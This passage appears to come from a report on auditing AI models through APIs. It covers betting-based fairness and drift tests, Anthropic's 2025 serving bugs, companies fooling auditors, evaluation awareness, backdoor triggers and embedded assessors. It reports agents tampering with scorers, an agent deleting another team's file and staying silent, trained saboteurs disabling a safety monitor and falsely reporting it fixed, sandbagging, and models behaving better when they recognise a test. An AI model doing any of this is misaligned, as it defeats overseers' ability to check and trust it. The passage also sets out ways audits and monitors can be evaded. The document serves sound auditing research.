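The proof assumes that people enter the test at random from the population. If they don't, the auditor has to know how likely each kind of person was to enter, or estimate it within known limits, and weight the results accordingly. This weighting lets an auditor use records collected for another purpose, but it forces the bets to be smaller, so detection takes longer.

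An auditor who doesn't care about very small gaps can allow a tolerance *ε* by playing two games at once, one betting that the first group does better by more than *ε* and the other betting that the second group does. The wait then depends on *Δ* − *ε* instead of *Δ*. With a true gap of 5 percentage points and a tolerance of 4, the limit on the expected wait is more than 25 times as long as with no tolerance. An auditor who sets the tolerance just below the gap that matters may wait a very long time for an alarm.

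Chugg and colleagues compared betting with permutation tests on data about credit defaults, health insurance and the US census. They ran the permutation tests on one batch of results after another, in two versions:

- **Uncorrected.** Every batch had the same false-alarm rate. This version occasionally detected unfairness sooner than betting did, but only with an overall false-alarm rate above 50%.
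- **Corrected.** The permitted false-alarm rate halved with each batch. If the auditor allows 5% overall, the tenth batch gets only about 0.005%. This version was usually slower than betting.

The betting test kept to the chosen false-alarm rate and nearly always needed the fewest observations for a given rate. In another experiment, a fair model was replaced with an unfair one after 400 rounds. All the tests took longer, but the betting test still did better than the corrected permutation test.

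The test is not guaranteed to detect a gap that opens and later closes, although it usually will if the gap lasts long enough. A fault that harms one group for a single weekend could go unnoticed.

### Shifts in a language model's behaviour

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) extends testing by betting to chatbots. In one example, a regulator has certified a model and wants to check through an API whether the deployed version still behaves the same way. For each prompt, a program collects one reply from each version, and a scoring program rates both replies from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity.

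A small neural network chooses the bets. It learns from earlier batches how the two versions' scores differ, and bets that the next batch will differ in the same way. This can reveal changes that an average hides. If an update makes some replies much more toxic and others milder, the average may stay the same, but the network can learn to bet on the extremes. After each pair of replies, wealth is multiplied by

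(1 + *φ*(old score) − *φ*(new score)) / exp(*ε*)

where *φ* is the function that the network has learned and *ε* is again a tolerance. Dividing by exp(*ε*) makes the gambler lose a little each round, so that wealth tends to grow only if the behaviour has changed by more than the tolerance.

Richter and colleagues tested the method with no tolerance by fine-tuning three open models to remove their safety training and saving ten altered versions of each. With at most 2,000 prompts per test, they detected nearly 80% of changes even for the altered versions of Llama 3 closest to the original. Larger changes took fewer prompts to detect. When they compared an unaltered model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

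Five versions of Llama 3, each trained on a different set of tasks unrelated to safety, gave more toxic replies on average than the original. One was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. When the tolerance equalled the difference made by changing only the sampling settings, the test detected all five versions in every run of 4,000 prompts. With a much larger tolerance, it detected few or none. For translation, the test needed only about 100 prompts to tell Llama 3 from a model that translated much better.

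The method needs a reliable scoring program, and none exists for some behaviours, such as deception. Richter and colleagues also warn that the method isn't designed to detect highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase.

The comparisons also require replies from the old version, which an outside auditor can no longer collect once the provider removes it. At 200 comparisons a day, 4,000 stored replies last 20 days, and reusing them would undermine the guarantee. An auditor who expects to monitor an endpoint for a year should therefore collect a large stock at the start.

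### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

The three bugs that degraded Claude's replies in 2025 show how long a fault can last even when the company runs its own checks. The first began on August 5, when Anthropic's system started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, 30 days after the bug began, and completed the rollout on its own platforms by September 16. It closed the incident the next day, according to its *Model output quality* (2025).

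The other two bugs date from late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts, or obvious syntax errors into code. It affected Sonnet 4 until September 2. The other sometimes made the system drop the most likely next token. Anthropic reversed the change behind it on September 4 for one model, but only on September 12 for another, after noticing more complaints.

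Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tries them on a small group first. Anthropic says these checks missed the bugs partly because the evaluations were too noisy and Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. It adds that symptoms differed between platforms, which made the complaints look random, and that privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

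An outside auditor would also have had trouble detecting the fault. Suppose Claude normally completed 80% of the auditor's tasks but only 60% of those sent to the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall rate would fall by 0.16 percentage points, and the auditor would need to run nearly a million tasks each before and after the fault began to detect the drop. With 16% affected, about 2,600 tasks each would be enough, but the share was that high for only one hour.

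The choice of endpoint would also have mattered, because on Google's cloud service the first bug affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, or one in 250,000. Misrouting tended to persist, since follow-up requests usually went to the same wrong server. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted, and some had a much worse experience than the overall percentages suggest. An auditor's 50 queries might so have gone almost entirely to unaffected servers or largely to faulty ones.

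The stray characters would have been much easier to detect. A healthy model almost never puts Thai words into an English answer, so one such reply justifies an investigation, and a program can check every reply for them with very little computation. But an auditor would have had to think of this symptom beforehand, or at least keep the replies and search them later. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

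Anthropic also plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, and still asks those users to report problems. One of the bugs could make the same prompt work once and fail the next time, so an auditor who repeats a suspicious query and gets a good answer hasn't ruled out a fault.

### Public trackers

Few public projects rerun full ability tests every day. Leshin and colleagues mention Daily-Bench, a 2025 project by Jacob Phillips, as one that repeats such tests over time. They note that these projects usually cost too much to cover many models and providers.

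Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched on December 1, 2026, tests each new release instead. Its 17 benchmarks cover risks from help with chemical weapons to sycophancy, and it reports on 78 models. The tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse each cover 54 models, but the test of cheating by agents covers only 20.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the cheating test, in which each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary to finish the task. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

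GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The difference between the two GPT models means little, because an average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from a single scenario in which the agent cheated a fifth of the time. A single scenario could not explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

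Testing at release makes sense for comparing models, and the dates of the newest reports suggest that it can be done quickly. But a tracker that tests each release only once can't show whether the endpoint still behaves the same way two months later.

### What limits the pace

Rate limits are a minor obstacle for short questions. Even at the web study's pace of 150 queries every three hours, described earlier, 1,090 questions take about 22 hours. Long tasks are much harder to repeat. If an agent needs four hours for each task and the auditor runs one at a time, 1,090 tasks take about six months. Running 50 at once reduces that to less than four days, but the auditor still pays for 4,360 hours of the agent's work.

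Repeating an audit can also make its questions less reliable. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data, but an auditor who tests a model through an API has to send the questions to the provider. If the provider trains on them, a later model may score better on those questions without being better in general. New questions avoid this, but they may be easier or harder than the old ones, which makes scores difficult to compare over time. A reasonable compromise is to reuse half the questions in each round and replace the rest. If scores rise only on the reused half, a likely explanation is that those questions leaked into the training data.

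When a provider retires a model, the series of measurements ends. The auditor can run the same questions on the successor, but any difference in scores reflects a difference between the two models rather than a fault in one. If the provider offers both models for a while, the auditor should test them side by side.

### Matching the schedule to the fault

The 22-day wait in the earlier example comes from spreading tasks evenly over the year. Fifty tasks a day add up to 18,250 a year, enough for 16 batches of 1,090. An auditor could save most of them, run a cheap change-detection test every hour or day, and send a full batch as soon as the test detects a change. For short questions, the batch's result would then arrive within about a day. The auditor should still run some batches on fixed dates, because a change-detection test can miss a fault that affects only some subjects or some requests.

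Different faults call for different schedules:

| Fault | Suitable check | When to run it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces or alters the whole model | Change detection with a few short queries | Every hour or day |
| Accuracy falls by several points | A full batch of questions | After a change alarm, and every month or quarter |
| A rare error with an obvious sign, such as stray characters | Varied queries, with an alarm at the first case | Throughout every day |
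| The model treats groups unequally | A betting test on live decisions, or a full set of paired queries if the auditor has no such access | Continuously with live decisions, otherwise at each release |
| A hidden behaviour that nobody has specified | A search by an auditor agent | At each release and after a large change |
| An agent cheats or fails on tasks that take hours | A small set of long tasks | At each release |

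None of these schedules suits a fault that slightly worsens 1% of replies and leaves no obvious sign. Finding it from outside could take hundreds of thousands of queries, so the auditor would need the provider's logs or reports from users.

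## When the company or the model treats the auditor differently

Every estimate so far assumes that the auditor gets the same replies as other users, which can be wrong for two reasons. The company may recognise the auditor's queries from the account, the network address or a published list of test questions, and answer them differently. Or the model may detect from the conversation that it is being tested and behave better than usual, even if the company treats the auditor like any other user.

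The two problems need different defences. The company's software can single out an account in a regulator's name, however realistic the scenario is, but an anonymous account can hide the auditor. Even then, a clumsy scenario will look like a test to the model, though a realistic one may not.

### A company that wants to pass

In 2020, the computer scientists Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan argued that a company can lie about the reasons for a model's decisions when outsiders have only remote access. In their "bouncer problem", a nightclub bouncer turns a woman away because of her race but tells her the problem is her shoes, and she has no way to check. Similarly, a lender whose model rejects a woman partly because of her sex can explain the decision with a substitute rule that uses only legitimate facts, such as "reject anyone who earns less than $30,000". This rule also rejects her, so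 a single decision and its explanation can't expose the lie.

If a lender says it refused a man because he earns less than $30,000, an approved applicant who also earns less than that would contradict the explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan concluded that a customer who collects several explanations is unlikely to find such a contradiction in practice. An auditor who can invent applicants has a better chance, because they can use paired queries to look for one. But this only works if the lender uses the same model for the auditor as for everyone else.

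*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a company that answers the auditor's queries with a fair model, then switches to a more profitable, unfair one after the audit. The new model has to repeat every answer the auditor recorded, since the auditor could send those queries again. The company can choose any answers for all other inputs.

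Godinot and colleagues measure how much room this leaves by the range that Yan and Zhang's auditor tries to narrow, between the largest and smallest demographic-parity gaps among the models that fit the recorded answers. A gap can be anything from −1 to 1, so this range is at most 2. If the company's type of model can produce any pattern of answers at all, the range is

2 − (share of the first group queried + share of the second group queried)

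Suppose the auditor queries 500 of 5,000 possible male applicants and 500 of 5,000 possible female ones. The range is 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8, because the company could still accept all the remaining men and reject all the remaining women, or the reverse. The range depends on how many people the auditor queries in each group, not which ones, so no strategy for choosing them can beat a random draw of the same size from each group.

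This result depends on several assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is finite, the model answers only yes or no, and the auditor knows which of two groups each input belongs to.
- The company sticks to the answers it has already given.
- The model can fit any pattern of answers, or the auditor doesn't know what type of model it is, which has the same effect.
- The auditor wants a guarantee that covers any model the company might switch to. An auditor who only wants to estimate the current model's gap may still gain from choosing queries cleverly, as in the active methods described earlier.

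Godinot and colleagues argue that the conclusion also holds for models that can match arbitrary answers on the audited inputs and stay accurate elsewhere, as large models often can. To see how ordinary models compare, they tested 500 configurations of four model types on three datasets, with audits covering 10% of the data. They measured each configuration's *capacity*, which is roughly how well it can fit random labels.

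The range generally grew with model capacity. On the two larger datasets, a company using linear models had little room to change some answers without changing others, because changing a linear model's answers in one place tends to change them elsewhere. On income data for 22,268 people, the range for some tree-based models came close to the maximum of 2. Even linear models were hard to audit on a small dataset of 395 students, because they could also fit most of it.

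An auditor can counter this kind of switch by returning later with a new random sample, which the company couldn't have prepared the unfair model for. This doesn't work if the company recognises the auditor every time. The company can then keep a fair model for the auditor's account and an unfair one for everybody else, and their outputs can differ on any input. More API queries don't help, because all of them go to the fair model.

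A company can also cheat without recognising the auditor. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who knows the test cases can correct the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The obvious defence is to use new, unpublished questions.

### Comparing API replies with public ones

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits*, propose that auditors send most queries through the official API and a smaller number through the public website, where they pose as ordinary users. If the company alters only its API replies, the two sources will sometimes disagree.

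By the rule of three, if the company alters 5% of API replies, 60 independent comparisons are enough to give an auditor about a 95% chance of catching at least one altered reply.

The calculation assumes that honest replies always match, which is reasonable when an API just returns a website's data in a form that suits programs. But Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the auditor doesn't strictly need the API in that case, since enough data from the website would answer the same question. At the other extreme, if nothing on the public site is related to what the API returns, the auditor has to rely on the API and can't detect manipulation.

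Chatbots fall between the extremes, because the product and the API can differ for the innocent reasons described earlier. Suppose 10% of honest pairs disagree. If the company also alters 5% of API replies, about 14.5% of pairs will disagree, and a single mismatch no longer shows that the company cheated. To detect that increase, the usual formula requires about 830 pairs on the sensitive subject and another 830 on a subject where the company has no reason to cheat. Even then, the result would show only that the disagreement rates for the two subjects differ.

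The method also fails in these cases:

- **The company alters replies selectively.** If it changes only the decisions on women over 60, comparisons that involve other applicants will all match.
- **The company recognises the mystery shopper.** Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that the public replies are genuine. A program that collects them has to pass for a human visitor, and a company that detects it can give it the same altered replies.
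- **The public has no access.** An outsider can't pose as a customer of a hiring tool that only employers use.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested their strategies in simulations, so their work shows what a dishonest company could do but not how many companies do it.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. The same year, Apollo Research and OpenAI worked on a training method that greatly reduced *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo reported that the models' growing ability to recognise its tests complicated the results. A model may scheme less in a test because it has recognised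 the test, even if the training has not improved it.

Automated audits are particularly easy for the tested model to recognise, because another AI model invents the user, the files and the results of every tool. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier measurements from 2026. In one, some models voiced suspicion of a test in 17% to 21% of audits. In the other, models that compared a Petri audit with a real conversation rated the audit less realistic 95% of the time.

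Anthropic tried two remedies in Petri 2.0, released in January 2026. A second model now checks each message the auditor agent is about to send and asks for a rewrite if it seems implausible. People also revised the seed instructions, for example by adding specific names and places and removing phrases that implied nobody was watching. For Claude models, the two changes together reduced stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. The checker alone reduced it by 37.2%, and the new seeds alone by 21.7%. These reductions are relative, so a 47.3% reduction would take a model that mentioned a test in 20% of conversations down to about 10.5%.

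Some clues that a scenario is a test cannot be removed. A seed that tests whether a model abuses unusual authority must give it that authority, which may itself look suspicious. Greater realism can also weaken a test. Several models took less unprompted initiative after the changes, apparently because they overlooked opportunities that now came later, among routine material.

### Spending more computation on realism

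Ahlqvist and colleagues went further in September 2026 with *critique refinement*. Before the auditor agent sends a message, a copy of the target model points out anything in the draft that looks like a test. The agent revises the draft, and the copy picks the version that seems more like real use. In the main experiment, the agent wrote four drafts of every message and revised each one twice. The best version of each draft was then compared with the others in pairs, with the loser eliminated each time, until one was left.

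They also built DISH, a tool for auditing coding agents. It runs the target inside software that programmers use, such as Claude Code, and intercepts the API traffic so the auditor agent can still control what the target sees.

The *realism win rate* is the share of comparisons in which a copy of the target, shown one transcript from an audit and one from real use, picked the audit as more realistic. A model that couldn't tell the two apart would give a rate of about 50%.

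| Target model | Standard Petri | With critique refinement | Coding audits, standard Petri | Coding audits with DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Critique refinement helped with all four models, but even the best result was far below 50%. The gains from DISH were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Combining the two methods worked best in the coding audits and brought GPT-5.5 to 9%.

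Strange tasks helped give the audits away, but so did something in the simulated environment. When Ahlqvist and colleagues began audits with the first messages from real programming sessions, even the best single method left win rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 below 20%.

An outside auditor can use both methods, since Ahlqvist and colleagues reached all their target models through APIs. But critique refinement makes audits more expensive and can cause them to drift from their intended subject. For GPT-5.5, the score for following the seed instruction fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Critique refinement also lets a copy of the target help design its own audit, which a scheming model could exploit. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this, but did not investigate it.

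Longer audits with many more attempts, using a similar amount of computation, produced worse behaviour from the targets but in less realistic conversations. They are probably the better use of the budget for an auditor who only wants examples of bad behaviour. Realism matters more to an auditor who suspects that the target behaves differently when it is being audited.

### What a fall in stated awareness leaves open

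A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In a separate experiment with 11 rounds of revision, Claude Opus 4.7's average score for stated awareness fell from 19% of the maximum to under 1%. Yet the realism win rate reached only 11%, meaning the model still picked out the real conversation in 89% of comparisons. That figure may exaggerate its awareness during an audit, because for the comparison the model had been asked to look for a test. Nobody can yet measure unstated awareness directly, but Ahlqvist and colleagues treat stated awareness as a lower bound and the comparison as something closer to an upper bound.

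The provider may also hide the text in which a model would express suspicion. The judges in this study could read Sonnet 4.6's reasoning, but only summaries of Opus 4.8's. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, they sometimes got neither the reasoning nor a summary. Such a model may score low only because its suspicions were in text the judges couldn't see.

How researchers lower stated awareness is another reason for caution. Anthropic's team revised Petri by hand to make models mention tests less often. Those changes could remove the clues that prompt a comment but leave others that the model notices without mentioning. Anthropic expected unstated awareness to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

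Recognising a test distorts the results only if it changes what the model does, and the September study gives mixed evidence on whether it does. Under critique refinement, scores for worrying behaviour rose for three of the four models and fell for GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 had refused harmful requests that the ordinary audits made openly, but it often went along with similar harm when it came up gradually in routine work. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, which the realistic scenarios seldom provoked. The scenarios differed in more than their realism, so the experiment can't show how much of the change in scores came from the models being less aware of the test.

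### Triggers that queries never reach

A model's behaviour may depend on whether it suspects a test, but it may also depend on other conditions that can be just as hard for an auditor to meet. Suppose a model gives sabotaged code only when the prompt contains a certain three-word phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion such phrases. An auditor who sent a million queries, each containing 1,000 different phrases, would have a 1 in 125,000 chance of including the right one.

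If every wrong phrase gets a normal reply, a cleverer search for the right one doesn't help, because the auditor can't tell which guesses were close. This is also why no strategy beat random sampling in Godinot and colleagues' result. Casper and colleagues write that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

Many triggers are easier to find than a secret phrase. A person might guess that a model treats users differently when they mention their employer or a particular law, and a few hundred queries could then confirm it. But an auditor can't create every condition. For example, a model might misbehave only after a live web search confirms that some future event has happened, and no prompt can test that before the event.

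### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues conclude that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter and can miss hidden triggers (backdoors) and inputs carefully designed by an attacker. They also can't separate the model from the filters around it, so they may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter that the company could later remove. When a language model explains a decision, the explanation often doesn't reflect how the model reached it.

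An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate which small changes to an input would push the output towards a failure, and apply them step by step. The auditor can also alter the model's internal activity, which may expose a fault without the input that normally triggers it. A little extra training can show whether the model still has dangerous abilities that it was trained to refuse to use.

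Internal access might even provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter users according to their politics. With queries alone, an auditor can only see whether the model does this in the conversations tested. If nothing in the model's internal activity distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence against this kind of flattery. But it is hard to establish that the information is absent, since a tool may fail to find information that is there.

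Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. They argue that inspecting a model's internals can reveal harmful abilities regardless of the setting in which the model runs. This would help auditors when a model recognises tests, but it is difficult with current tools. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that thoroughly analysing large models remains an open challenge.

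But Casper and colleagues also concede that some black-box attacks are competitive with white-box ones, especially against language models, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective. Some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a white-box method on an open model and trying the results on the closed models, which an outsider can also do. White-box tools had mixed effects in AuditBench, and access to the weights added little in Liu and Yang's stroke study, both planted-flaw tests described earlier.

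Those results are evidence that access to the weights does not automatically make an audit better. They are much weaker evidence on whether audits need that access, because neither test involved a secret phrase or a model that behaved better because it was being audited. In those cases, black-box access limits even the most skilled auditor. White-box access gives the auditor a chance of success, though the tools are still unreliable.

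### Assessors inside OpenAI

Companies can also widen API access without handing over the weights. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the nonprofit METR (2026) received the model's raw chain of thought (its written reasoning) and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation.

By autumn, several evaluators wanted to work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some of the most serious risks, which can arise while a company is still using the model internally. Its example is the attack that summer by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face. It also lists evaluation awareness among the limits of outside testing. GovAI's *Embedded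 Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends continuous assessments inside companies, with detailed reports at least every quarter.

That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI then published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16, naming four organisations. The table draws on that announcement, on long extracts from it in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and on two assessors' statements: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

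| Organisation | What it examines | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people inside OpenAI for four months, with selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training | A place for its interpretability researchers, who use the company's own platform |
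| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date | Versions of the model saved during training, and records of training, tests and monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site, with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests |

For the problems in this section, access to OpenAI's records may matter more than access to its models. If a model has tried to get around its supervisors during ordinary work at OpenAI, METR could find evidence of it in the logs, and there was no auditor's test for the model to recognize. METR can also look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, while an outsider with only an API key can do neither.

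The company still decides what the assessors see. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI may refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got, which should help readers judge whether OpenAI withheld anything important. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Critics made the same complaint about the whole programme. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for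 such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but says the pilot does not fulfil Altman's promise.

Limits on publication may matter as much as limits on access. OpenAI can ask both Apollo and Transluce to redact confidential material, though each may say how the redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

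METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see. An audit through a public API reaches less of the system, but anyone with an account can repeat it while the same model is available.

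## The human work that remains after setup

An API audit is easy to rerun because a program stores the questions, settings and scoring rules. But each round still requires human work, and auditors seldom publish how many hours it takes.

### Keeping questions and labels current

In an audit that uses a judge model, producing fresh human labels probably takes more time than any other regular task. At the earlier estimate of 67 hours a round, a quarterly audit needs about 267 hours of labeling a year.

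That estimate assumed two minutes per reply, which is close to a measured time for short items. For *AgentHop* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific papers, seven people checked 1,078 questions. The median check took 88 seconds, and one person could do roughly 30 to 40 an hour. That figure leaves out 187 checks that took more than five minutes, on the assumption that the reviewer had stepped away, so it may also leave out some of the hardest questions. Only one person checked each question, which saved time, but nobody could measure how often two reviewers would agree.

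*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) estimates that a trained person needs 6 to 8 minutes to score a five-minute conversation with a voice assistant. Three people who each score 100 conversations a week would spend about 35 hours in total. The paper describes an alternative in which two AI judges score the conversations for a few dollars a week and people check 10% of the scores. It estimates a saving of around a hundredfold, which seems too high because the plan keeps full human review for two of the eight qualities scored, and just listening to 100 five-minute conversations takes one person more than eight hours.

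People also have to revise the seed instructions for an auditor agent, and Anthropic doesn't report how many hours this takes. New research can prompt more revisions. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 test in which Transluce gave models the same tasks from different kinds of user. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but they give an auditor whose seeds mostly feature AI researchers a reason to write some with other users.

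### Two hours with five models

In January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues tested how well a person and an auditor agent could work together. They prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which they trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The agent, Anthropic's internal version of Petri, turned about 700 seed instructions into about 2,100 transcripts. It also scored and summarised each transcript and wrote an overall report on each model.

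Sam Bowman, a co-author who does the same job in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, then had two hours to pick out the saboteurs. Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Two hours is enough to read only 12 transcripts at ten minutes each, so Bowman depended on the agent's scores to decide what to read.

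The agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, which Treutlein and colleagues had trained to do as much damage as possible. They had trained the other two on subtler sabotage. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the evidence disappeared when it combined thousands of them. If 20 transcripts out of 2,000 score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.08. The benign models also behaved erratically, which hid such small differences. The agent would have succeeded without human help if it had compared the saboteurs with the ordinary Sonnet 4.5, which behaved better than the benign models.

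A program could do part of Bowman's job by listing the worst transcripts instead of averaging across all of them. A person would still have to interpret them, because one benign model had also given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, and a rule that rejected any model with one alarming transcript would have rejected that model too.

The saboteurs were an easy case because they made no effort to hide. One, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, disabled the monitor's deception detection and reported the problem fixed. A single transcript like that is strong evidence. If a model deliberately worked slightly below its ability, its transcripts would show only what look like honest mistakes, so an auditor would have to compare its average performance over many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their agents make this comparison effectively. The agent could also read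 the models' private reasoning and write the start of their replies, which many public APIs don't allow. However, Bowman found overt sabotage in all three models without relying on confessions.

People do much worse when the sabotage is hidden. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 people audited records of AI safety research, with AI assistance and 90 minutes per audit. Their AUC over 104 audits was 0.59, close to guessing, while the best AI auditors reached 0.73 to 0.74.

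### Sorting 1,000 flagged transcripts

Suppose an automated audit flags 1,000 transcripts, half of the flags are false, and a person needs ten minutes to read each transcript. Reading them all takes about 167 hours, or four working weeks, and half of that time goes to false flags. At the pace of the *AgentHop* reviewers, reading them would take 25 to 33 hours, but a long conversation with tool calls is harder to check than a short question.

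A program can try to confirm each flag before a person reads the transcript. It might resend the same messages ten times and have a judge from another company score the new replies. The saving depends on how many false flags it removes:

| What the program removes | Transcripts left | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 167 hours |
| 30% of false flags and 5% of true ones | 825 | 138 hours |
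| 80% of false flags and 5% of true ones | 575 | 96 hours |
| All false flags and no true ones | 500 | 83 hours |

When the target returns text, 30% may be more realistic than 80%. If the judge misread a harmless response, the target will probably respond the same way when the test is rerun, and the other judge may misread it too. A program can do better when the target returns numbers, because it can recompute the reported effect, as in Liu and Yang's stroke study.

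The program will also discard some real faults, especially rare ones. If a fault recurs in only 5% of attempts, there is a 60% chance that it won't appear in ten attempts. The auditor should read a random sample of the discarded transcripts. In the 80% case, the program discards 425, of which 25 contain real faults. Reading 50 of them should turn up about three real faults and takes about eight hours, which brings the total to 104 hours.

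Grouping similar transcripts can save more time than improving the program, since even a perfect program leaves 83 hours of reading. If the 575 transcripts fall into 40 groups and a person reads three from each, the reading takes 20 hours. But the reader could then miss one dangerous reply in a group of mild ones, much as two of the saboteurs were hidden in the averages.

### People and models searching together

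Researchers combined human and machine searches before auditor agents became common. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdaTest++, in which a language model suggests test inputs and a person decides whether the audited model has failed them. The person can ask in plain words for particular tests, such as sentences that mention immigration favourably, and sort tests into topics. Six researchers who study algorithmic harms tried an early version, and Rastogi and colleagues turned the testers' strategies into reusable prompts.

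Six practitioners from a technology company then used the finished tool for 30 minutes each. Three looked for bias in a Microsoft classifier that labelled text as positive, negative or neutral, and three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot based on GPT-3. They found an average of 0.83 failures a minute, across 26 topics. For example, the classifier rated "He was born into a wealthy family" positive and "He was born into a poor family" negative. The tool's language model generated 80% of the failing tests for the classifier and 64% of those for the bot.

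In the AdaTest++ study, the people testing the bot first drew ideas from their own experience. One wrote sums after noticing a child's maths textbook nearby. Later, surprising suggestions from the language model gave them new directions to explore. The study doesn't show that AdaTest++ made people faster, because all six participants used it and the earlier AdaTest's rate of 0.6 to 2 failures a minute came from simpler tasks.

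Participants could also label a test "Not sure", and those testing the bot used this label about six times each, often for questions of taste. More tests would not resolve these cases, so someone has to go back and decide what counts as a failure.

Models newer than GPT-3 find some mistakes that experts miss. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models and human experts reviewed tests for AI agents. The stored solution to one test dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models flagged this, but the experts did not, perhaps because they knew there was a good scientific reason for it. In another case, the experts added a formatting rule that was arguably unnecessary. These are individual cases, but they suggest that an auditor should review what only the models or only the experts found, not just the findings they share.

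### Faults that affected users notice

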